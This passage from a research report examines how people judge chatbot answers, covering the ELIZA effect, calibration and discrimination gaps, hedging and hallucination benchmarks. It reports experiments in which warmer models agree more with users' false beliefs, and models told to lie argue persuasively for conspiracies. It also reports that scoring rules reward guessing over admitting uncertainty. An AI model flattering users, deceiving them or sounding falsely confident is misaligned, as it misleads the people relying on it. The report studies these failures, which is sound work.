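Readers may also rely more on surface cues when the material is harder. In a three-round evaluation of several models' answers to interdisciplinary tasks, people relied more on these cues as the tasks grew denser. Fluent wording, orderly structure and plausible-looking citations concealed distortions of meaning. One likely reason is that a dense answer takes much longer to check, while its polish is just as quick to notice. But the evaluators' criteria also became more finely divided over the rounds, so the density of the tasks may not be the only cause.

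### ELIZA and the pull of conversation

Long before language models, people responded to much simpler programs as if someone were there. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a description of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, swapped words such as "me" and "you", and put the pieces into a template. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", it could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

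In its best-known form, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that role because a therapist can ask about something obvious without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, although the program had no information about boats and no purpose in asking. In the terms of the museum clerk example, the users supplied the pragmatic content themselves.

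Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. This is only an anecdote, and she may just have wanted to type in private, but many people have since noticed the same tendency. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe the *ELIZA effect* as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. They think that knowing a chatbot is a program may not be enough to stop people responding as though it had a human-like mind.

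Freire and colleagues compare this to seeing faces in clouds and call it *linguistic pareidolia*. They also cite a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, in which people watched triangles and circles move and described a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. The comparison allows for some learning. A person who knows that a cloud is water vapor may still see a face in it without believing the face is real. Similarly, someone might keep feeling that a chatbot understands her and still decline to rely on what it tells her about a medicine.

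Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to somebody soon fades with ELIZA but survives in conversation with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline over a long exchange, and that better performance may strengthen the ELIZA effect without justifying it. The second point matters more to the reader in practice, because ELIZA's odd answers regularly reminded people what they were dealing with, and current chatbots produce far fewer of them.

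ELIZA made hardly any factual claims, so people's reactions to it show little about whether they would have believed such claims. The Penn State experiment on false health answers provides part of the missing evidence. McVerry reports that a more conversational chatbot weakened users' belief that machines lack the human touch.

### Reading a transcript and using a chatbot

Unlike participants who read a finished conversation, a real user chooses the question, knows why she is asking, and can challenge an answer that looks wrong. In logs of real conversations, some users recognize a chatbot's error and pursue it over several turns. We can't tell from these cases how many errors users miss, because users don't object to errors they haven't noticed. Live use also has dangers that reading a transcript doesn't, because the chatbot can tailor its answer to the user and agree with what she already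 thinks.

A chatbot's manner can influence the people using it, even when they are free to check its answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and had access to fact-checking tools. A warm manner made people agree more often with the chatbot's incorrect answers. Whether people checked an answer depended largely on the kind of user they were, and some always checked while others never did. The study tested warmth rather than eloquence, so it doesn't replicate the Radboud experiment.

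*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared true and false arguments in a much larger set of experiments. In live conversations, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower average belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants also rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and came away trusting AI more.

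These models were directed to mislead people, whereas a chatbot that hallucinates has usually been asked an ordinary question. The experiments still bear on the Radboud finding, because both sides of the argument came from fluent models. When wording doesn't distinguish the two sides, readers have to judge the content, and these participants often couldn't do that well enough for the true side to be more persuasive. However, large changes of belief were more common among people who heard the case against the conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations.

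The same experiments show why a credibility rating is a poor substitute for a decision. When participants wrote mock social media posts, conversations that debunked a conspiracy had a large positive effect on the posts, while conversations that promoted one had little effect. The promoting conversations moved people's beliefs toward the conspiracy much more than they changed what people posted. Writing a mock post is closer to an action than choosing a number on a scale, though it is still not the same as posting for real.

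The Radboud ratings could overstate or understate how much readers rely on the chatbot's answers. A reader might find the eloquent chatbot credible but still look up its answer before betting on it, or give it a middling score and then repeat its answer to friends. To measure this reliance, experimenters could pay readers for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and fine them for each mistake. They could then count right and wrong decisions, as in the example of Readers A, B and C, and see whether fluent wording changes which answers people accept.

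### Less human-like wording

Developers could change a chatbot's manner if it misleads people. Freire and colleagues list cues that designers add to make a program seem human, including names, voices, emotional language and references to itself as "I". A chatbot can do without many of these. For example, it can drop "I'd be so happy to help!" from before "The museum closes at six" without leaving out any information about the museum.

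The best evidence for such a change concerns warmth. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute trained chatbots to sound warmer and evaluated more than 400,000 responses. The warmer models made 10 to 30% more mistakes on important topics such as medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user seemed upset or vulnerable. Models trained to sound colder showed no comparable loss of accuracy. Yazan and colleagues found that people agree more with a warm chatbot's errors. Together, these findings suggest that warmth can make the model wrong more often and the user less likely to object.

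The case for making answers curt is much weaker. In the imaginary ratings used earlier, fluent answers scored 8 when correct and 6 when wrong, and curt, correct answers scored 6. Suppose that curt, wrong answers scored 4. If a developer made every answer curt, ratings would fall from 6 to 4 for wrong answers and from 8 to 6 for correct ones. The gap would still be two points, so readers, like Reader B, would trust the chatbot less without getting better at telling which answers to trust. Less human-like wording would help readers tell correct answers from wrong ones only if it lowered trust in wrong answers more than in correct ones, and the Radboud tie is no evidence that it does.

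The loss in usefulness is harder to estimate and depends on what developers remove. Removing compliments and exclamation marks probably matters little to most users, though someone frightened about a diagnosis may ask fewer questions of a chatbot that sounds cold. Removing explanations would reduce usefulness much more. A patient who reads "Twice daily" may need to know whether to take the tablet with food, and a student who gets only a final number learns nothing about the method.

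Curt answers also give a reader less to check. Suppose a chatbot writes that a museum closes at six, an hour after the last admission at half past five. An attentive reader will notice that those times are only half an hour apart, so something must be wrong. If the chatbot had written only "Six", she couldn't have caught the mistake. But longer explanations also tend to raise readers' confidence, so the detail helps only those who examine it. A sensible compromise would be to drop the warmth and keep the complete sentences, so that readers have the same details to check but less reason to like the chatbot.

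## The Irvine experiments: the model's confidence and the reader's

When a language model chooses between possible answers, it gives each one a probability, and the answers it picks with a high probability are right more often than the ones it picks narrowly. Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities, and fluent wording doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2025), Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues compared these probabilities with the confidence of people who read the same answers. They also tested whether different wording could convey some of the model's confidence to readers.

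### Two confidences in one answer

The researchers had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answer 350 multiple-choice questions from a test bank that runs from high-school to professional level. A third model, GPT-4o, gave short answers to 336 trivia questions.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain how researchers can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities. Suppose a model must answer a question by writing A, B, C or D. If the probabilities are 0.72 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.08 for C and 0.05 for D, the model answers A with a confidence of 0.72. A short-answer question has no fixed list of options, so researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure confidence from the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false".

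The readers were 301 native English speakers in the United States (UC Irvine, 2025). In the first set of experiments, 122 of them saw the models' usual explanations. Each person got 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. On the multiple-choice questions, participants then picked an answer themselves with the model's answer still in view. The researchers skipped this step for the trivia questions because it might have tempted people to look up the answers.

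The researchers chose questions to cover every level of model confidence, so participants saw more hard ones than an ordinary sample would contain. GPT-4o correctly answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. The harder set gave readers plenty of errors to find, but it also means the amount of overconfidence in the study may not carry over to everyday use.

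### Calibration error and AUC

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into bins by the confidence they received, such as all those between 80% and 90%. In each bin they took the distance between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, then averaged the distances, giving fuller bins more weight. The result is the *expected calibration error*:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

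For discrimination they used the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", which counts how often right answers outrank wrong ones:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer scored higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a reader rates ten answers and uses only two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |

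Her calibration error is 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.67| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.50|, or 0.18. For the AUC, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. She gave the right answer 90% and the wrong one 60% in 8 pairs, rated the two equally in 12, and rated the wrong answer higher in 4. Ties count as half, so her AUC is (8 + 6) ÷ 24, or 0.58, a little better than guessing.

Now suppose someone persuades her that chatbots are less reliable than she thought, and she takes 18 points off every rating. Her calibration error drops to about 0.06, but her AUC stays at 0.58 because her ratings still rank the answers in the same order.

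### The two gaps

With the models' usual explanations, readers did worse than the models on both measures.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

The researchers call the difference in calibration error the *calibration gap* and the difference in AUC the *discrimination gap*. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were poorly calibrated mainly because they were overconfident. They gave high ratings to many answers that the model had only narrowly favored over the alternatives and that were often wrong.

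The GPT-4o row is the most informative. Its calibration gap was only 0.024, partly because GPT-4o was underconfident on the trivia questions, but its discrimination gap was 0.188, the largest of the three. Readers had a fairly good idea of how often GPT-4o was right, but they could barely tell which answers were wrong.

Readers who thought they knew a subject were not clearly better at this. With GPT-3.5, those who rated their own expertise above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and the researchers found no evidence that the difference was real.

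The explanations apparently reflected little of the model's confidence. The Irvine team suggests two possible reasons, though it tested neither. The first is that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training makes models produce them whether or not the model is confident in the answer. The second is that once a model has written "The answer is A", the most likely continuation is an argument for A, even if the model gave A only a slightly higher probability than B.

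### What longer explanations did

In a second set of experiments, 179 people read explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. A third version had no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

The answer was already fixed when the model wrote the explanation, so a longer explanation could not make it more accurate. Yet readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. Their AUC, which measures how well their confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence that length made no difference to it.

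On average, the Irvine readers seem to have treated length itself as a sign of quality, although a longer answer can give an attentive reader more to check.

Other experiments have found the same rise in confidence. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

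*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the length of GPT-5's explanations affects how often people catch errors in them. The 24 participants judged 15 answers to reasoning problems, seven of which had a wrong conclusion planted at the end of otherwise intact reasoning. They caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. This suggests that errors are easiest to catch in medium-length answers, but each length had only two or three wrong answers, and the medium ones may have contained easier mistakes.

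Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the content of explanations instead of their length. High-school graduates judged whether a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were correct. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw an explanation defending it, the model's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, or arguments both for and against the answer.

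| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.53 |
| Explanation defending the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.58 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.58 |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.61 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.60 |

The last column follows from the other two, as the scores of Readers A, B and C did. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against made people better at telling right from wrong. Their figures don't quite support this, since people shown the raw reasoning did just as well, and even those shown a one-sided defense did better than those shown only the answer. With 25 people in each group, some of these differences may be chance. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, so this is the best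 choice where a wrong answer does serious harm. But even the best AUC here is about the same as that of the Irvine readers who saw ordinary explanations.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The explanations in the second set of Irvine experiments also differed in how much doubt they expressed. The researchers told the model to explain why it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. They used all three wordings for every question, whatever the model's actual confidence, so "I am sure" could accompany an answer in which the model had little confidence. The wording strongly affected readers' confidence in the answers, which was lowest with "not sure" and highest with "sure" for all three models.

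The researchers then worked out what would have happened if the wording had matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they assigned "not sure" to answers with confidence up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" to those between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" to the rest. They kept only the ratings where the participant happened to have seen the assigned wording. Because the researchers linked wording to confidence only in the analysis, no participant used a chatbot whose doubts always matched its confidence. UC Irvine's announcement, however, describes the wording in the experiment as linked to internal confidence.

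| Model | Calibration gap, usual wording | Calibration gap, matched wording | Discrimination gap, usual wording | Discrimination gap, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.160 | 0.046 | 0.162 | 0.057 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.137 | 0.071 | 0.144 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 0.024 | −0.030 | 0.188 | 0.092 |

Matching closed 71% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2, and it left readers of GPT-4o better calibrated than the model. It closed the discrimination gap by 65%, 35% and 51% for the three models, in the same order. The readers' AUC rose from about 0.6 to between 0.65 and 0.69. This is a real improvement, but a reader at 0.69 would still rank a wrong answer above a right one in almost a third of comparisons. Readers who depend entirely on the model's signal could not do much better than the model, and GPT-3.5's own confidence, with an AUC of 0.751, ranks a wrong answer above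 a right one about a quarter of the time.

These figures probably make matching look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers picked the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same ratings. For GPT-3.5, they also report averages over all the cut-offs they tried: an AUC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203. By those averages, matching closed a bit under two-fifths of each gap. But the method could do better in practice, because someone who used a matched chatbot for months could learn that its expressions of doubt were worth heeding, which the participants had no chance to do.

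The effect doesn't depend on one stock phrase. In another experiment with 81 people, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrite their usual explanations in a more or less confident tone, which produced more varied wording. After matching, the readers' AUC was 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2.

However, the reasons GPT-3.5 gave for being unsure were sometimes nonsense. In one question, a moving cart hits another cart and sticks to it, and the task is to choose what the two then have in common. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. The researchers' instruction to explain why it was not sure then produced the claim that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A shorter version of the explanation ended by naming a wrong option as correct. A reader who wanted only a signal of confidence would have been better off with just the sentence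 "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

### Better judgment, but not better answers

Matched wording helped readers judge the multiple-choice answers but did not help them answer the questions. Across these experiments, participants chose the same option as the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. In ordinary life they could have looked the answer up or asked someone, and they would have known when to do so if the wording had warned them about the questions the model was likely to get wrong.

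*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which more informative AI confidence did improve people's decisions. The 110 participants answered each question before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answers. In four groups the AI was right 66% of the time, but its confidence had an AUC of 0.5, 0.76, 0.89 or 0.99, where 0.5 means it did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The participants' final accuracy was 67%, 69%, 73% and 78%, respectively. A fifth group, whose AI was right only 55% of the time but had an AUC of 0.99, also reached 78%. That was 11 percentage points higher than the group with the more accurate AI and an AUC of 0.5.

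An AUC of 0.99 is far above anything the Irvine team found in a language model, and most of the benefit came at the top of the AUC range. Raising the AUC from 0.5 to 0.76, roughly the level of GPT-3.5, added only two percentage points.

### Newer models

Models newer than GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o seem to be better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5 had a calibration error of 0.067 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069, each with an accuracy of about 76%. The error fell from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.096 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures can't be compared directly with the Irvine figures of 0.104 and 0.154 because the questions differ, but the improvement within the Claude Sonnet family is clear enough.

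Higher model accuracy affects the two gaps differently. Readers who are 80% confident in every answer are 28 points overconfident if the model is right 52% of the time, as GPT-3.5 was, but only 4 points overconfident if it is right 76% of the time. Their calibration improves without their learning anything, but their discrimination doesn't. If models get better at ranking their answers by how likely they are to be correct, while their explanations stay equally persuasive, the discrimination gap could widen. No one appears to have repeated the full Irvine comparison with the latest models, so this remains a prediction.

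Repeating this work has also become harder, because outside researchers can't always read the token probabilities. According to an error message quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, the company's interface does not support them for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Researchers can instead ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer, but this costs much more.

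That method could also overcome another limitation of the Irvine study, in which researchers who could see the model's confidence chose the wording. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth used repeated answers to train GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence as a number (*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, 2025). The model's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 on grade-school mathematics problems, but it rose less in subjects outside the training.

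Most real questions also don't have four options or a one-line answer. The trivia experiment shows that the discrimination gap isn't limited to multiple choice, but a chatbot's reply about pensions or a medicine may contain a dozen claims, some reliable and some not. A single "I am somewhat sure" at the top doesn't show which are reliable. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested finer displays of uncertainty, including one for individual tokens. Participants were more confident in the model when it was right than when it was wrong, but none of the displays significantly changed that difference. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer did reduce participants' confidence in their own final answers, from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale, so they became a little more doubtful in general, as Reader B did.

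### One answer at a time

A much larger experiment found that people respond only weakly to signals of confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a block's acceleration as force multiplied by mass instead of force divided by mass. Most participants also saw a signal of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence.

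On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence signal at 3.77 and those with a low-confidence signal at 3.62. The same participants also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. They could hardly tell a correct dose from one several times too high, and a low-confidence signal barely lowered their ratings.

Warren and colleagues paired high and low confidence equally often with right and wrong answers, so they did not test a signal that matched the facts. The effects of confidence and correctness did not depend on each other, so a perfectly matched signal would have added them, and right answers would have scored an estimated 0.3 points above wrong ones instead of 0.15. As in the Irvine study, discrimination would have improved considerably in relative terms but remained poor.

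The difference in how strongly people reacted may come from the study design. Each Irvine participant saw 40 answers with all three wordings mixed, so "I am not sure" stood out against "I am sure". Someone who sees a single answer labelled "low confidence" has nothing to compare it with. Regular chatbot users are closer to the Irvine participants in this respect, but they scroll past many answers without putting a probability on any of them. The Irvine researchers asked for that probability every time, which may have made people pay more attention to the wording than they usually would.

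## The words "I'm not sure": whether models mean them and readers understand them

In the Irvine experiments, the researchers decided which answers came with "I am sure" and which with "I am not sure", but an ordinary chatbot has to produce such words itself. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that makes a speaker less committed to a claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". If a chatbot writes, "I'm not sure, but I think the museum closes at six," the hedge helps the reader only if the model has some internal signal of doubt, its hedges follow that signal, and the reader adjusts her trust in the answer by roughly the right amount.

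### Measuring doubt by asking again

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. None of the answers expressed doubt, but anyone who saw all three would conclude that the model was guessing.

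Researchers use the same idea to put a number on a model's doubt. They ask a question several times, letting the model pick its tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a second program checks which answers contradict each other. That program has to compare meanings, since "six o'clock" and "6 p.m." are the same answer. The confidence in an answer is then

confidence = 1 − (other answers that contradict it ÷ all other answers)

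Suppose a chatbot answers the museum question ten times, saying six o'clock six times, seven o'clock three times and five o'clock once. Four of the nine other answers contradict each "six", so its confidence is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56. Each "seven" gets 0.22, and the "five" gets 0.

This is one of many methods that estimate a model's confidence from its outputs alone, without token probabilities. Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 of them in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. No method was best for every model and question set, but those that combined several signals did well in most conditions.

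Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures its consistency, not its accuracy. A model that has learned a common mistake may give the same wrong answer every time. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews how well various confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones on realistic factual questions. The AUC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, and it averaged 0.79 in one large study the paper cites. So models have a usable signal of doubt, but it misses many errors.

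A model could decline to answer when the signal is low, which researchers call *abstention*. Yona and colleagues simulated this for a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of them, and the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above. Yona and colleagues therefore want models to give the doubtful answers with hedges that reflect the model's confidence, which they call *faithful uncertainty*.

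### How closely the wording follows the doubt

To test whether hedges are faithful, researchers need to assign numbers to hedging phrases. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) took these numbers from psychological research on how people interpret such phrases.

| Phrase | Confidence it stands for |
|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0.20–0.30 |
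| Possible | 0.40–0.55 |
| Likely | 0.55–0.70 |
| Quite likely | 0.70–0.80 |
| Very likely | 0.80–0.90 |
| Certain | 0.90–1.00 |

An answer's faithfulness score is 1 minus the distance between how sure it sounds and how confident the model is. If the chatbot's confidence that the museum closes at six is 0.56 but it states this flatly, the answer sounds fully certain and scores only 0.56. "It is likely that the museum closes at six" scores about 0.93, if "likely" is given the middle value of its range.

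A model that always sounded certain would score well on a test full of easy questions. To prevent this, researchers sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and give each bin equal weight. Such a model then scores about 0.5, because its high score in the top bin and low score in the bottom one average out. Eikema and colleagues found that three open models scored barely above 0.5, and that asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only a little.

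This test assumes that a model should use hedges as people do. But a model could have its own consistent usage, such as writing "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.9. A reader could learn that usage, as one learns that a colleague's "might" means "will". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each model, they averaged its confidence, as measured by repeated answers, over all the sentences that contained a given hedge. They then measured how far this average was from the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

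| Model | Average error, same set of questions | Average error, different set | Spread of the hedges' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Someone who had worked out what GPT-5's hedges meant on one set of questions would be off by an average of 26 points on another. The error for Gemini 3.1 Pro is much smaller, apparently because its hedges all have nearly the same value. The last column measures this spread as the standard deviation of the hedges' values divided by their average. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's average were 0.8, a spread of 0.08 would mean that its hedges typically differed from that average by only about six points. Such hedges are easy to predict, but a reader learns almost the same thing from "possible"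 as from "very likely".

For most of the models, the hedges fell in a similar order from one set of questions to the next. But much of this agreement arose because Liu and Cohan had counted a plain statement with no hedge as one of the phrases. When they left plain statements out, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, a reader could learn something from whether an answer contains a hedge, but much less from which hedge it is.

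Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, got somewhat more encouraging results by comparing hedges with the correctness of the answers. They gave each hedge the value that people assign to it and tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 on several sets of questions. The hedges separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics. When Duan and colleagues recalculated the values from each model's own record of right and wrong answers, the hedges in a single answer were about as informative as methods that compare several answers. Someone who had these values for a model could use its hedges to judge how reliable its answers are, but ordinary readers don't have them, and Liu and Cohan's results suggest that the values would change with the subject.

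Even a well-placed hedge might not come from doubt. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question names something obscure. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) looked inside a small model, Qwen3-4B, to see what produces its hedges. They gave it puzzles such as one where a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box. The pencil is in the blue box if the puzzle rules out both red and white, but if it rules out only white, the right answer is that the pencil might be in the blue one.

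The model wrongly sounded certain in 14% of the undecided puzzles when it answered in words. When it was supposed to express doubt by saying "I don't know", it failed to do so in 27%, and when asked to rate its certainty from 1 to 5, it gave the top score in 80%. Mazzaccara and colleagues then identified 20 patterns of internal activity linked to uncertainty. Strengthening these patterns corrected 32 of 34 answers that had wrongly sounded certain. Suppressing them in puzzles the model had got right eliminated its expressions of uncertainty. Suppressing the patterns linked to certainty had no such effect, so the model seems to express certainty by default.

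Qwen3-4B "means" its hedges in this limited sense, because they depend on an internal state that changes with the evidence. But the puzzles contain all the evidence needed to answer them, whereas answering a question about a museum depends on what the model retained from training. Larger models, and models that reason before answering, may also be less overconfident.

### Why tests reward a guess

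Kalai and colleagues blame much of this overconfidence on the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it guesses and 0 if it declines, so it should always guess. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests therefore trains it to guess.

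They propose to subtract points for errors and to state the rule in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is greater than 0 exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the penalty is 3, although Kalai and colleagues print 2 by mistake.

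The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and would have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. One guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong on average, while the other declines to answer those 30.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 70 |
| 1 | 52 | 70 |
| 3 | 4 | 70 |

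Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding special tests for hallucination will help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

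This arithmetic better explains why models fail to abstain than why they fail to hedge. A marker who checks only the hour might accept "probably six" but would give it no more credit than "six", so the score doesn't teach the model when to add "probably". Later training seems to add to the problem. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that models have fairly well-calibrated confidence after the first stage of training, and that training on people's preferences then makes them more overconfident.

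### Errors and abstentions in the leading models

Some tests do penalize guessing. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, asks for facts in subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize abstentions. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0, so a wrong answer in effect subtracts one point.

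In the version current in autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong, which leaves about 9% that it declined or answered only partly. So when the model didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this share the *hallucination rate*:

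hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. When they lacked the right answer, they almost always declined or gave a partial answer. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the next lowest rate, at 8%. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. It also doesn't show how many right answers a model withheld because its confidence was low.

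A more capable model may abstain less. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Anthropic similarly reports that its Mythos 5.1 model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

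A model's score sometimes includes another model's work. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, had passed 9% of the questions to Opus 4.8. The entries for Fable 5.2 also include such a fallback.

These questions are deliberately hard, and Artificial Analysis removed the ones that most models could already answer, so error rates on everyday questions should be much lower, though they are not zero. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time, on which the best model scored 92.4%. A reader who gets the right answer to an easy question could still get a wrong one by asking again the next day.

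### Training a model to hedge

Eikema and colleagues trained models to hedge according to how consistent their answers were. They had a model answer each of 5,654 factual questions ten times, then compared every answer with the other nine to measure the model's confidence in it. They looked up the phrase for that level of confidence in their table, and another language model worked the phrase into the answer. Finally, they trained the original model on the rewritten answers so that it would hedge suitably in a single attempt.

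In the museum example, "six" has a confidence of 0.56, so the training text would be "It is likely that the museum closes at six." The model would also train on "It is unlikely that the museum closes at seven." Eikema and colleagues kept all ten answers to try to change how the model expresses its answers without changing how often it gives each one. They also tried a simpler version that leaves the answer unchanged and adds a sentence such as "It is likely." The scores below are for PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts.

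| Faithfulness score | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
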